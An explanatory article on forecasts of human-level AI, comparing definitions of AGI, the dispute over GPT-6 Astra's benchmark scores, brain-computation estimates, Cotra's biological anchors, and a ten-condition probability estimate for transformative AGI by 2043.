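# Forecasts of human-level AI in software: what remains to be solved, and how it might become widely available

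## What is being forecast, and what would count as reaching it

Human-level AI in software is a computer program that matches people across intellectual work that needs no body, such as programming, legal analysis, mathematics, bookkeeping or designing experiments. Researchers have offered dates for such a program since the 1950s, and many people now call it artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forecasters define AGI somewhat differently, and a change of definition can move a date by decades. It therefore helps to settle, before comparing dates, what the program would have to do and whether a forecast is about when it will exist or when ordinary people will be able to use it.

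### Models, training and running costs

The AI programs in question are models, which are mathematical functions containing a very large set of adjustable numbers. These numbers, called weights, determine the model's output for any input. During training, the developer runs the model on huge amounts of text and practice problems, measures the error in each output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After a great many such steps, the weights hold the model's skill and normally stay fixed. Running the trained model to do work is called inference.

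Training a model is a large one-off expense, but copying its weights afterwards costs almost nothing. Software differs from human experts mainly in this way, since each new surgeon takes as long to train as the first. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation, to train the model it released in September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

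Each running copy still uses chips and power, though, and users pay each time they run one. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, where a token is a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word. A single human-level program could therefore be copied into millions of workers without further training, but only as fast as someone supplies the hardware to run them.

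### The competing definitions

Surveys of AI researchers define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, including plumbing and nursing as well as desk work. They define full automation of labour as the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

In a 2023 survey, the median answers were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, even though the two sound like nearly the same event, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND drafted by language models and directed and checked by the researchers, reports these dates and attributes the later one to a need for economic deployment as well as capability.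 That explanation seems doubtful, because full automation in the survey refers to what machines could do, not what employers have adopted. The gap seems instead to show how strongly wording affects the answers.

OpenAI's founding charter, quoted in Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, uses a different definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." If "most" means more than half by value, a program without a body could qualify only if desk work made up more than half of the total. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects, in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, that deciding which work is economically valuable is itself a value judgement. OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly used another test, whether systems could generate at least $100 billion in profit,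 which Tech Trenches describes as a payout threshold.

Metaculus, a website where members of the public enter forecasts, avoids such arguments by naming specific tests. Its question about "weakly general" AI uses four tests, none of which requires a body. According to *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, they include reaching the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages. Another is to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with less than the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

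The site's question about the first general AI system sets a much harder test, and one unified system must pass every part. The system must hold a two-hour conversation, with text, images and audio, in which judges try to identify the machine. It must also assemble a model car from the instructions people get. *In what year will we have AGI* gives the remaining requirements: an average of 90% on a broad test of knowledge, with no subject below 75%, and correct first attempts at 90% of a set of programming problems.

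The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts and practised forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys, uses a definition of AGI that includes a cost limit. As Lee (2026) summarises it in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, AGI must surpass top-10% experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

| Definition | Work it includes | Physical work? | Standard and cost |
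|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI in software | Intellectual work in general | No | Matches people; no price limit |
| HLMI | Every task | Yes | Better and cheaper than human workers |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Yes | Better and cheaper than human workers |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Depends on what makes up "most" | Outperforms people; no price limit |
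| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four tests | No | Fixed pass marks |
| Metaculus, first general AI | Four tests, including a model car | Yes | Fixed pass marks |
| LEAP panel | 90% of non-physical work | No | Above top-10% experts, at up to five times human cost |

The Metaculus questions can eventually be checked, but this requires a narrower target, which Sarma and colleagues think probably makes the dates on such sites earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. A system could explore every room of the game and still be bad at accounting. The harder question is too broad for anyone interested in software, because it also requires a capable robot and could stay open even if a program could do all desk work.

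### Existence, availability and use

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often treat as one. Capability existence is reached when a system first has a given ability, probably inside the company that developed it. Operational deployment comes when people have built that ability into widely used products or ways of working. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or geopolitics become large enough to measure. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different stages.

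Wide availability comes between the first stage and the second. A system is widely available when many people and firms can get it, afford it and run enough of it. A firm needs access to a system before it can reorganise its work around it, and may then take years to start reorganising.

The historical evidence on these delays is mixed, and the two examples Sarma and colleagues cite measure different things. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it, which is a delay between adoption and economic effect. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, which is a delay between release and use. Its growth is good evidence that software can reach people quickly, but rather weak evidence about how soon software changes what an economy produces.

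AI could reach one of these stages without reaching the others. Suppose a program does all remote work as well as a person but costs $10,000 an hour. It would be human-level AI in software, because that definition has no price limit. It would not be HLMI, even leaving physical tasks aside, because people are cheaper. It would also fail the LEAP panel's cost limit wherever the human alternative costs less than $2,000 an hour. Few firms could afford to use it for ordinary work, so it would not be widely available. The hourly price might mislead, however, if the program worked much faster than a person. If it finished in one hour what takes a person 200 hours, the work would cost $50 per human hour, which is cheap for many professions.

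Suppose a program costs a few cents per job and fails one job in five. People presumably fail much less often at most paid work, so the program probably would not match them. It would complete a project of five jobs, each depending on the one before, only about a third of the time if the failures are independent (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Firms might still use it on a vast scale wherever checking an answer is quicker than producing one. A program well short of human level can therefore be widely available and widely used, so the number of users is poor evidence that human-level AI has arrived.

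A third program is as good as any professional and cheap to run, but its developer keeps it inside the company. Sarma and colleagues mention legal, regulatory and strategic reasons why this might happen. Outsiders couldn't use the program and would have trouble even confirming that it existed, so a public forecasting question might stay open long after the capability had been reached. The company could also use the program for AI research, which might affect people before they could use the program themselves.

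### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

These distinctions were put to the test on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, at first to a limited set of organisations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that people looking back in a few years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model" (quoted at greater length in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to judge for themselves, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era," Axios reported.

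One of the most quoted scores came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. People can solve all of the games. OpenAI stated that Astra "saturates" the benchmark with 99.9%, meaning that the test has practically nothing left to measure. ARC Prize, which built the benchmark, published two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

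The model was the same in both cases, but the harness differed. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a harness is the software around a model that controls which tools the model can reach, what it retains between requests and how it handles its context (the text it can take into account at once). ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations so that earlier work remains usable.

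In ARC Prize's results, the choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% on the Standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for the higher figure. It says the two settings "better match real-world performance" and do not specifically target the benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) made the same point about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier model got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the settings on. The 99.9% figure is probably the better guide to what a customer can get done.

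The Standard harness is better for comparing models, and on it scores rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra. TNW also reports that a rival model, Claude Opus 5, went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness from Nvidia. Much of the gap between these models and a perfect score apparently came from memory handling, which engineers can add outside the model.

Neither figure shows whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra was very efficient in these games. Using the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Whether it can acquire any skill a human can remains open, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect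 score would not prove AGI, and it accordingly declined to call Astra AGI.

The charter's definition instead requires evidence about paid work. Tech Trenches points out that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. OpenAI published scores on other practical tests, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. But its tables compare Astra with other models, not with people, so they cannot show that it outperforms humans at most work.

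Under another definition, AGI arrived years before Astra. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. On his view, the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow.

Joscha Bach, a researcher who adopted the term AGI early, sets a much higher standard, arguing that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet or use vast computing power on simple questions. Ben Goertzel, another early adopter, has used Astra and finds that it speeds up things he could do anyway but lacks a creative spark. The critic Gary Marcus estimated that Astra might meet one or two of ten criteria he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang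 afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

Most of this disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed about the scores. Astra meets the loosest definitions, but nobody has shown that it meets the strict ones, such as human-level AI in software. Evidence for that would have to cover intellectual work in general, including long and open-ended jobs.

### How to read a forecast

A forecast without a definition may be impossible to score. Lee gives the example of the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, which ends its predictions for the following twelve months with "AGI 2027". Unlike most forecasters, Benaich grades his old predictions in public. He graded two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But he did not define AGI for this one, and after the argument over Astra, his readers could easily disagree about whether it came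 true.

When a forecast defines what it is predicting, the date is often a median, meaning the forecaster thinks arrival is equally likely before or after it. For a group, the median is the middle answer. A median doesn't show how widely the possibilities are spread. Two people might both give 2035, while one sees a 5% chance of arrival before 2029 and the other a 30% chance. For anyone making plans, that difference could matter more than the shared date.

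Some forecasters instead give a probability by a fixed date. Inc. Russia reports that in November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. The earlier 50% amounts to a median of 2028, and the new figure puts his median somewhat earlier.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define this, roughly, as AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the best researchers in the world without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. At the lower end of that range, arrival by then is less likely than not.

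Their forecast of the superhuman researcher is made "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown." To turn it into an unconditional forecast, a reader also needs the chance of a slowdown and the chance that the system arrives in time despite one. For illustration, if arrival in 2027 has a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and a slowdown has a 30% chance, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. The same person could therefore think that arrival in 2027 is likely if nobody slows down, but less likely than not overall.

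Small differences in probability can also look large when they fall on either side of 50%. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, rejects the claim that the superhuman researcher will likely arrive in 2027, but he puts the chance at "not so far under 50%". His estimate may be only ten or twenty percentage points below those of the forecasters he disagrees with. He adds that a collective slowdown would lengthen the timelines.

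That possibility was serious by late 2026. Live Science reported in October that AI executives had jointly called for slower development, and Lifland and colleagues use their forecast to argue for a pause. If the companies slow down substantially and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, its absence will be very little evidence about whether the forecast was sound.

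## Forecasts based on the computing power of the brain

One long-standing method of forecasting when human-level AI will arrive starts from the human brain, the only thing that already has human-level abilities. The forecaster estimates how much computing the brain does, predicts when a machine of the same power will be affordable, and then adds some time for developing the software. The first two steps produce numbers that others can check later. The third is much harder, and forecasters disagreed about where the software would come from.

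### Estimating the brain's computing power

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Robot vision programs already did similar work. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

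Moravec checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second when playing, or a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is rather weak because he had no independent way to measure that fraction.

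The philosopher Nick Bostrom got a higher figure in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He multiplied the brain's 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections to other neurons) per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, to get roughly 10^17 operations per second. He treated this as an upper bound and Moravec's 10^14 as a lower one. The brain seems to be very redundant, since large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

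*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) probably gives the most careful estimate. Joseph Carlsmith wrote it for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He measured computing in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he thought each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, far less often than Bostrom had assumed. Synapses would then receive a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, matching the brain would take 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

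Carlsmith also revisited the retina, which does more than Moravec's calculation allowed for, such as anticipating motion. Artificial neural networks that predict the retina's output suggest 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second for the retina alone, and therefore 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain. Carlsmith was very unsure of these numbers and took them as weak evidence that his main range was too low.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software. He put the chance that a machine would need more than 10^21 at under 10%. Both are estimates of what would be sufficient, and they don't show whether a better design would need less. The uncertainty matters a great deal for forecasts. One forecast, which multiplies the probabilities of ten conditions together, assumes 10^20 to 10^21, near the top of Carlsmith's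 range.

### Hardware dates and the missing software

Moravec expected supercomputers to pass his figure within about ten years, but he didn't think this would matter much, because nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when people were so much cheaper. He therefore estimated when the necessary hardware would cost about $1,000, which is part of making it widely available, and predicted that home computers would have it before 2030.

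Moravec thought most of the software would come from learning. Programs that read text or recognised speech had begun as hand-written rules, but as computers became faster, developers increasingly let them learn from examples. He imagined large computers at a factory doing the training and the manufacturer then copying the results into many cheaper machines. AI companies now work in much the same way. He attributed the field's slow progress between 1960 and 1990 to hardware, because the computing power available to a typical AI program had barely changed over that period.

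Moravec did not expect cheap hardware to bring human-level intelligence immediately. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines running at 10^14 instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, about two decades after the date he gave for the home computer.

Bostrom expected the fastest supercomputers to reach his lower bound between 2004 and 2008, and his upper bound between 2015 and 2024. He looked to neuroscience for the software, which would require discovering the brain's learning rules and the initial wiring of an infant's cortex, the outer layer of the brain where most high-level processing happens. He argued that this wiring might be fairly simple. In one experiment, scientists redirected visual signals in newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, and that part became sensitive to visual features. If the cortex is a general-purpose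 learner, engineers may not have to copy a separate inborn design for every ability. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough by about 2012.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil also predicted, in 2005, that the software would come from reverse-engineering the brain, and he gave 2029 as the date for human-level AI. In a hardware forecast published earlier, he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021).

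The hardware forecasts were accurate for supercomputers but less so for cheap machines. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, already above his lower bound. By 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer had passed his upper bound too. Carlsmith puts its price at about $1 billion and its speed at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second.

Carlsmith also mentions a chip that cost about $10,000 and ran at up to 10^14 FLOP per second, or 10^10 per dollar. If instructions and FLOP are roughly equivalent, the chip provided a tenth of the computing power per dollar that Moravec's $1,000 machine required, with ten years left before his forecast date. It provided one two-thousandth of what Kurzweil's required, with three years left, so Kurzweil's forecast was almost certainly much too early.

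Neuroscience did not produce the software by the time Bostrom expected. He thought backpropagation, which calculates how to change each weight in a neural network to reduce its error, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train far larger models. His general idea that a simple learning method with enough hardware could replace hand-written knowledge has proved more accurate than his expectation that the method would come from neuroscience. In 2008 he added that he saw less than a 50% chance that superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best humans in practically every field, would be developed by 2033.

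### Cotra's biological anchors

These forecasts estimated the cost of a machine that could run a human-level program, but not the work of producing the program. Carlsmith points out that training a model requires running it many times. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, trained on about 5 million games. Training uses computing and data to produce software that nobody knows how to write directly, so estimating its cost is a first step toward quantifying the software problem.

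In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used this idea to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect at least as large as the industrial revolution. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. She had no direct way to know, so she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors.

The lifetime anchor is the computing a human brain does while growing up. The evolution anchor is the computing done by all the animal brains in the evolutionary history that led to ours. Between them are anchors for a neural network that uses about as much computing per second as the brain. The training bill for such a network depends on how many examples it needs and on the horizon, which is how long it must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost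 at once, while one learning to run a research project might wait months. (Later forecasts use "time horizon" for the length of task a trained model can complete, which is a different quantity.)

The table shows how strongly the choice of anchor affects the result. The three middle rows are illustrations, not Cotra's own figures, and assume 10^15 FLOP per second and 10^13 training examples.

| Anchor | Rough calculation | Training computation |
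|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds | 10^24 FLOP |
| Brain-sized network, one-second horizon | 10^15 × 10^13 × 1 | 10^28 FLOP |
| Brain-sized network, one-hour horizon | 10^15 × 10^13 × 3,600 | about 4 × 10^31 FLOP |
| Brain-sized network, one-year horizon | 10^15 × 10^13 × 3 × 10^7 | about 3 × 10^35 FLOP |
| Evolution | All the animal brains in our evolutionary history | more than 10^40 FLOP |

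Cotra weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it and combined them into one probability distribution over the computing required. She then estimated how much computing a developer could afford in each future year, based on companies' spending, the price of computing and the efficiency of training algorithms. A new algorithm that halves the computing required for a given result has the same effect as doubling the hardware, so forecasters combine these factors into "effective compute". The probability for each year is the share of the distribution that falls within the amount of computing developers could afford by then.

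According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the results were a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The wide range of anchors affected the median less than one might expect because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, as Alexander explains in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimates.

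The model gives only the probability that some project could afford the training. Cotra warned that in the short run other things, such as data or safety testing, might hold AI back even if the computing was affordable. She thought that in the long run someone was likely to have found another way to develop it.

Two years later, Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her own median to about 2040, with a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. AI had progressed surprisingly fast, and she had come to think that training with short horizons might be enough. But she had also adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI, which accounted for part of the ten-year shift.

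### The lifetime anchor and GPT-4

The lifetime anchor is the only one that developers have clearly passed. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second does about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 30. If a computer could learn as efficiently as a child, that much computing should be enough to train it to an adult's level.

Cotra gave this anchor little weight, and hardware prices at the time help explain why. A thousand of the $10,000 chips that Carlsmith mentions could do 10^24 FLOP in about four months at full speed. Many companies could have afforded $10 million of hardware in 2020, yet none had anything close to human-level AI. Training methods also required far more practice than people need, such as 5 million games of Go, which is more than anyone could play in a lifetime.

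GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train by Alexander's figure, a tenth of the anchor. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 times the anchor. GPT-4 was very capable, but it did not match people across the range of intellectual work. If the brain runs at about 10^15 FLOP per second, a lifetime's worth of computing was not enough to produce human-level AI with the methods of 2023.

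GPT-4 counts against the lifetime anchor at Carlsmith's best guess for the brain's computing power, but not across his whole range. At 10^17 FLOP per second, the top of his main range, a brain does 10^26 FLOP in 30 years, five times Epoch's estimate for training GPT-4. At 10^21 FLOP per second, it does 10^30.

GPT-4 also doesn't show that human-level AI must take more computing than a human brain does in a lifetime. People learn within a lifetime, so it is possible to learn that efficiently. However, a newborn's brain has a structure shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, whereas the weights of a model like GPT-4 start out random. It's unclear how much this head start is worth, and GPT-4's shortcomings are compatible with either a small or a large one. If Bostrom was right that the cortex is mostly a general-purpose learner, the head start may be small, and a better training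 method could produce human-level AI with less computing than companies already use. If the head start is large, developers have to make up for it with more computing, more data or better design.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky thinks forecasts based on the brain's computing power fail because "the resource gets consumed differently" by brains and computers. The human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because neurons and chips obviously use energy in very different ways. Yudkowsky argues that they also use computation in very different ways, and that the computing comparison seems more reasonable only because people know less about how a brain or a future AI would use computation.

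In his account, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much computing AI requires at each level of that knowledge. Forecasters have a good graph only of how much computing is available.

Yudkowsky's main example is Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, which he says predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when supercomputers would reach 10^13 operations per second, Moravec's estimate at the time of the brain's computing power. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec's own history of his estimates, describes a more cautious forecast based on the same figure, that a $10,000 computer would have that power by about 2020 or 2030. That hardware forecast was correct, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's complaint about the software.

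Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that the power comparison lacks the features that make the computing comparison informative. AI had improved systematically as developers used more computing, and it had begun to succeed at vision and speech as machines came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's computing power. Karnofsky wrote that he would also be interested in a forecast based on electricity if all of this were true of it. He saw more reason to expect engineers to use computation about as well as the brain does than to match its use of power.

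He also disagreed about the model's purpose, and read it as a soft upper bound on the date of transformative AI. If training an enormous model by brute force would eventually work, then by the time anyone could afford it, someone would probably have built transformative AI that way or found a cheaper way. A new idea would only bring the date forward. Even the evolution anchor, which Karnofsky agreed was a poor central estimate, implied about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century.

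This argument assumes that the brute-force method works, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond the level of GPT-3. The evidence since 2021 mostly favours Karnofsky. Alexander finds that the scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with more computing, have mostly held. He notes one break in the trend around 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer before answering, but he thinks it too small to be the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected. Others might reasonably consider it a bigger change. The present approach has yet to produce human-level AI on the strict definition, so nobody has shown that the bound holds for AI at that level.

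Yudkowsky did better on the dates. He expected AI well before 2050 because he thought researchers would find better methods if existing ones were going to take that long. An earlier arrival would be consistent with Karnofsky's upper bound. But Cotra had written that she preferred to treat her probabilities as a rough central estimate, and most forecasters now think 2052 is late for a central estimate.

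### Why the dates moved

Most of the difference between Cotra's median and later ones comes from the efficiency of algorithms. Cotra acknowledged in her report that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of programs that classify images. They found that a 2019 program needed about 44 times less computation than a 2012 program to reach the same accuracy. The requirement therefore halved about every 16 months, an improvement of roughly 1.7 times a year.

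Cotra thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower than progress on a simple image test, because researchers could work directly on the test but couldn't measure progress on a system that did not yet exist. She assumed progress of about 1.3 times a year. Using Epoch's data, Alexander puts the actual figure for frontier models at about 3.0. He explains that measured progress depends heavily on the task, and that researchers had already found most of the easy improvements in classifying images but had many more left to find at the frontier of AI.

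The other inputs were much closer. In Cotra's model, effective compute grew by a factor of about 3.6 a year, while Epoch's figures give 10.7. If AI needed 10^12 times as much effective compute as developers had in 2020, they would get there in about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one. The full model is more complicated, but Alexander reports a similar effect in an updated version that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model in 2025, the median moved to 2030.

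Cotra's model also allowed too little for this kind of surprise, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as forecasters' current median. Alexander quotes one reason from Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who had pointed out that the model used single values for the rates of progress in hardware and algorithms when it should have used a range for each. A range wide enough to include 3.0 would have made an early date much more likely, even with the same central guess.

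None of this shows that 2030 is right. The growth rates have been measured, and Cotra's guess about algorithms was clearly too low. But the claim that her date was some twenty years too late rests on comparing it with newer forecasts. The amount of computing that human-level AI needs is still unknown, and Crox's correction did not reduce that uncertainty.

According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts of this general kind had central estimates in the 2030s by early 2026. Some later forecasts no longer use the brain to estimate how much computing AI will need. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still measures progress in effective compute, but it bases its estimate of the amount needed on the length of the coding tasks that existing models can complete.

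## A forecast built from ten conditions multiplied together

Even if a developer can afford enough computing power, other things could keep human-level AI from being built or from reaching ordinary users. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) listed ten conditions that would all have to hold, estimated a probability for each and multiplied them to get 0.4%. Neither is dismissive of AI. Ari Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics. They wrote the forecast for an essay contest held by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance between about 10% and 45%.

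The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that such systems must be working on a large scale by 2043, and called this transformative AGI. They set "human cost" at $25 an hour, which was more than about 90% of the world's workers earned. That amount has to cover running the program, a share of its training, and a robot body where the job needs one.

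This is much harder to achieve than human-level AI in software, which the authors thought might well exist by 2043 at a higher price. Their forecast is useful here mainly because it combines the inventions still needed and the obstacles to wide availability in one calculation.

The chance that two events both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given that the first has happened. The calculation uses the same rule for ten events, so each percentage in the middle column below assumes that all the conditions above it hold.

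| Condition, by 2043 | Chance, given those above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Industry builds enough chips and power plants | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
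| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| A pandemic does not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| A depression does not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

The first three conditions most closely describe human-level software at the price of human labor, and together they give 3.8%. The last five, which cover politics and disasters, multiply to 38%, so a reader who was certain that all the technical conditions would be met would still forecast 38% unless they also changed those five estimates.

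### Algorithms and learning

The first condition requires algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cited rapid progress on Go, images, protein structures and text as evidence for it. They also cited four problems that had resisted years of effort as evidence against it. Neural networks had barely begun to make robots walk. The OpenWorm project had spent a decade simulating a worm with 302 neurons, but the simulated worm still could not crawl or eat. Experts had repeatedly promised self-driving cars within a few years and been wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but by 2022 there was a worldwide shortage of them.

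These cases are weaker evidence about software than they seem. Walking and driving involve controlling a body, which writing software doesn't. OpenWorm was trying to copy an animal's nervous system, but matching the animal's abilities doesn't require that. Radiology is closer to desk work, but demand for radiologists depends on both what AI can do and whether hospitals use it. One radiology developer quoted in the paper blames the slow adoption partly on medical regulation and on hospitals that won't share their data. The better argument is that all these jobs include many kinds of rare situations, and a program that handles common cases well may still fail in those.

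Evidence from 2026 suggests that 60% was somewhat low. GPT-6 Astra's results in unfamiliar games show some of the general learning the authors thought was missing, though nobody has shown that it can learn nearly any job.

The second condition is that AI must learn skilled work in less calendar time than people do. People learn most of it by trying, seeing what happens and trying again, over 20 to 30 years. Faster chips can't shorten that time much if each attempt takes place in the real world. An AI chef that needs to taste one soufflé before improving the next can't bake a hundred in sequence any faster than a human chef. If developers had a program by the early 2040s that learned exactly as people do, they might have to wait until about 2073 for it to become a chemist or a lawyer.

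The authors saw three ways around this. Developers could build realistic simulations of jobs, collect huge records of people doing them, or let many copies of a program practise at once and pool what they learn. They estimated a 40% chance that some such method would work for enough jobs in time.

Critics found this condition hard to justify, because developers already train many copies of a program in parallel. Ten thousand copies could together gain ten thousand hours of experience in an hour. Sanders replied that real feedback is often slow or expensive, and that he struggled to imagine a program learning to teach swimming by practising on thousands of children. He agreed that the condition would not matter if the right algorithms already existed in 2023. It is a serious obstacle only if they arrive late, so its probability depends heavily on when the first condition is met.

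Evidence since 2023 mostly contradicts the forecast on this point, at least for software. Astra usually solved those games in fewer actions than a typical successful player, and developers went from GPT-3 to Astra in six years without giving any model decades of practice. But much professional work lacks the quick, clear feedback that games provide. For example, a manager may not find out for a year whether hiring someone was a mistake.

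### The cost of an hour's work

The third condition has the lowest probability and affects the result most. To estimate the cost of running a human-level program, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started with how much computation the brain does. Earlier estimates, including Carlsmith's best guess, were around 10^15 FLOP per second. They raised this by a factor of about 1,000, because in one study it took an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate a single biological neuron. They added another factor of about 100, because a neuron fires about once a second but, in their view, computes whether to fire about 100 times a second. This gave them 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second.

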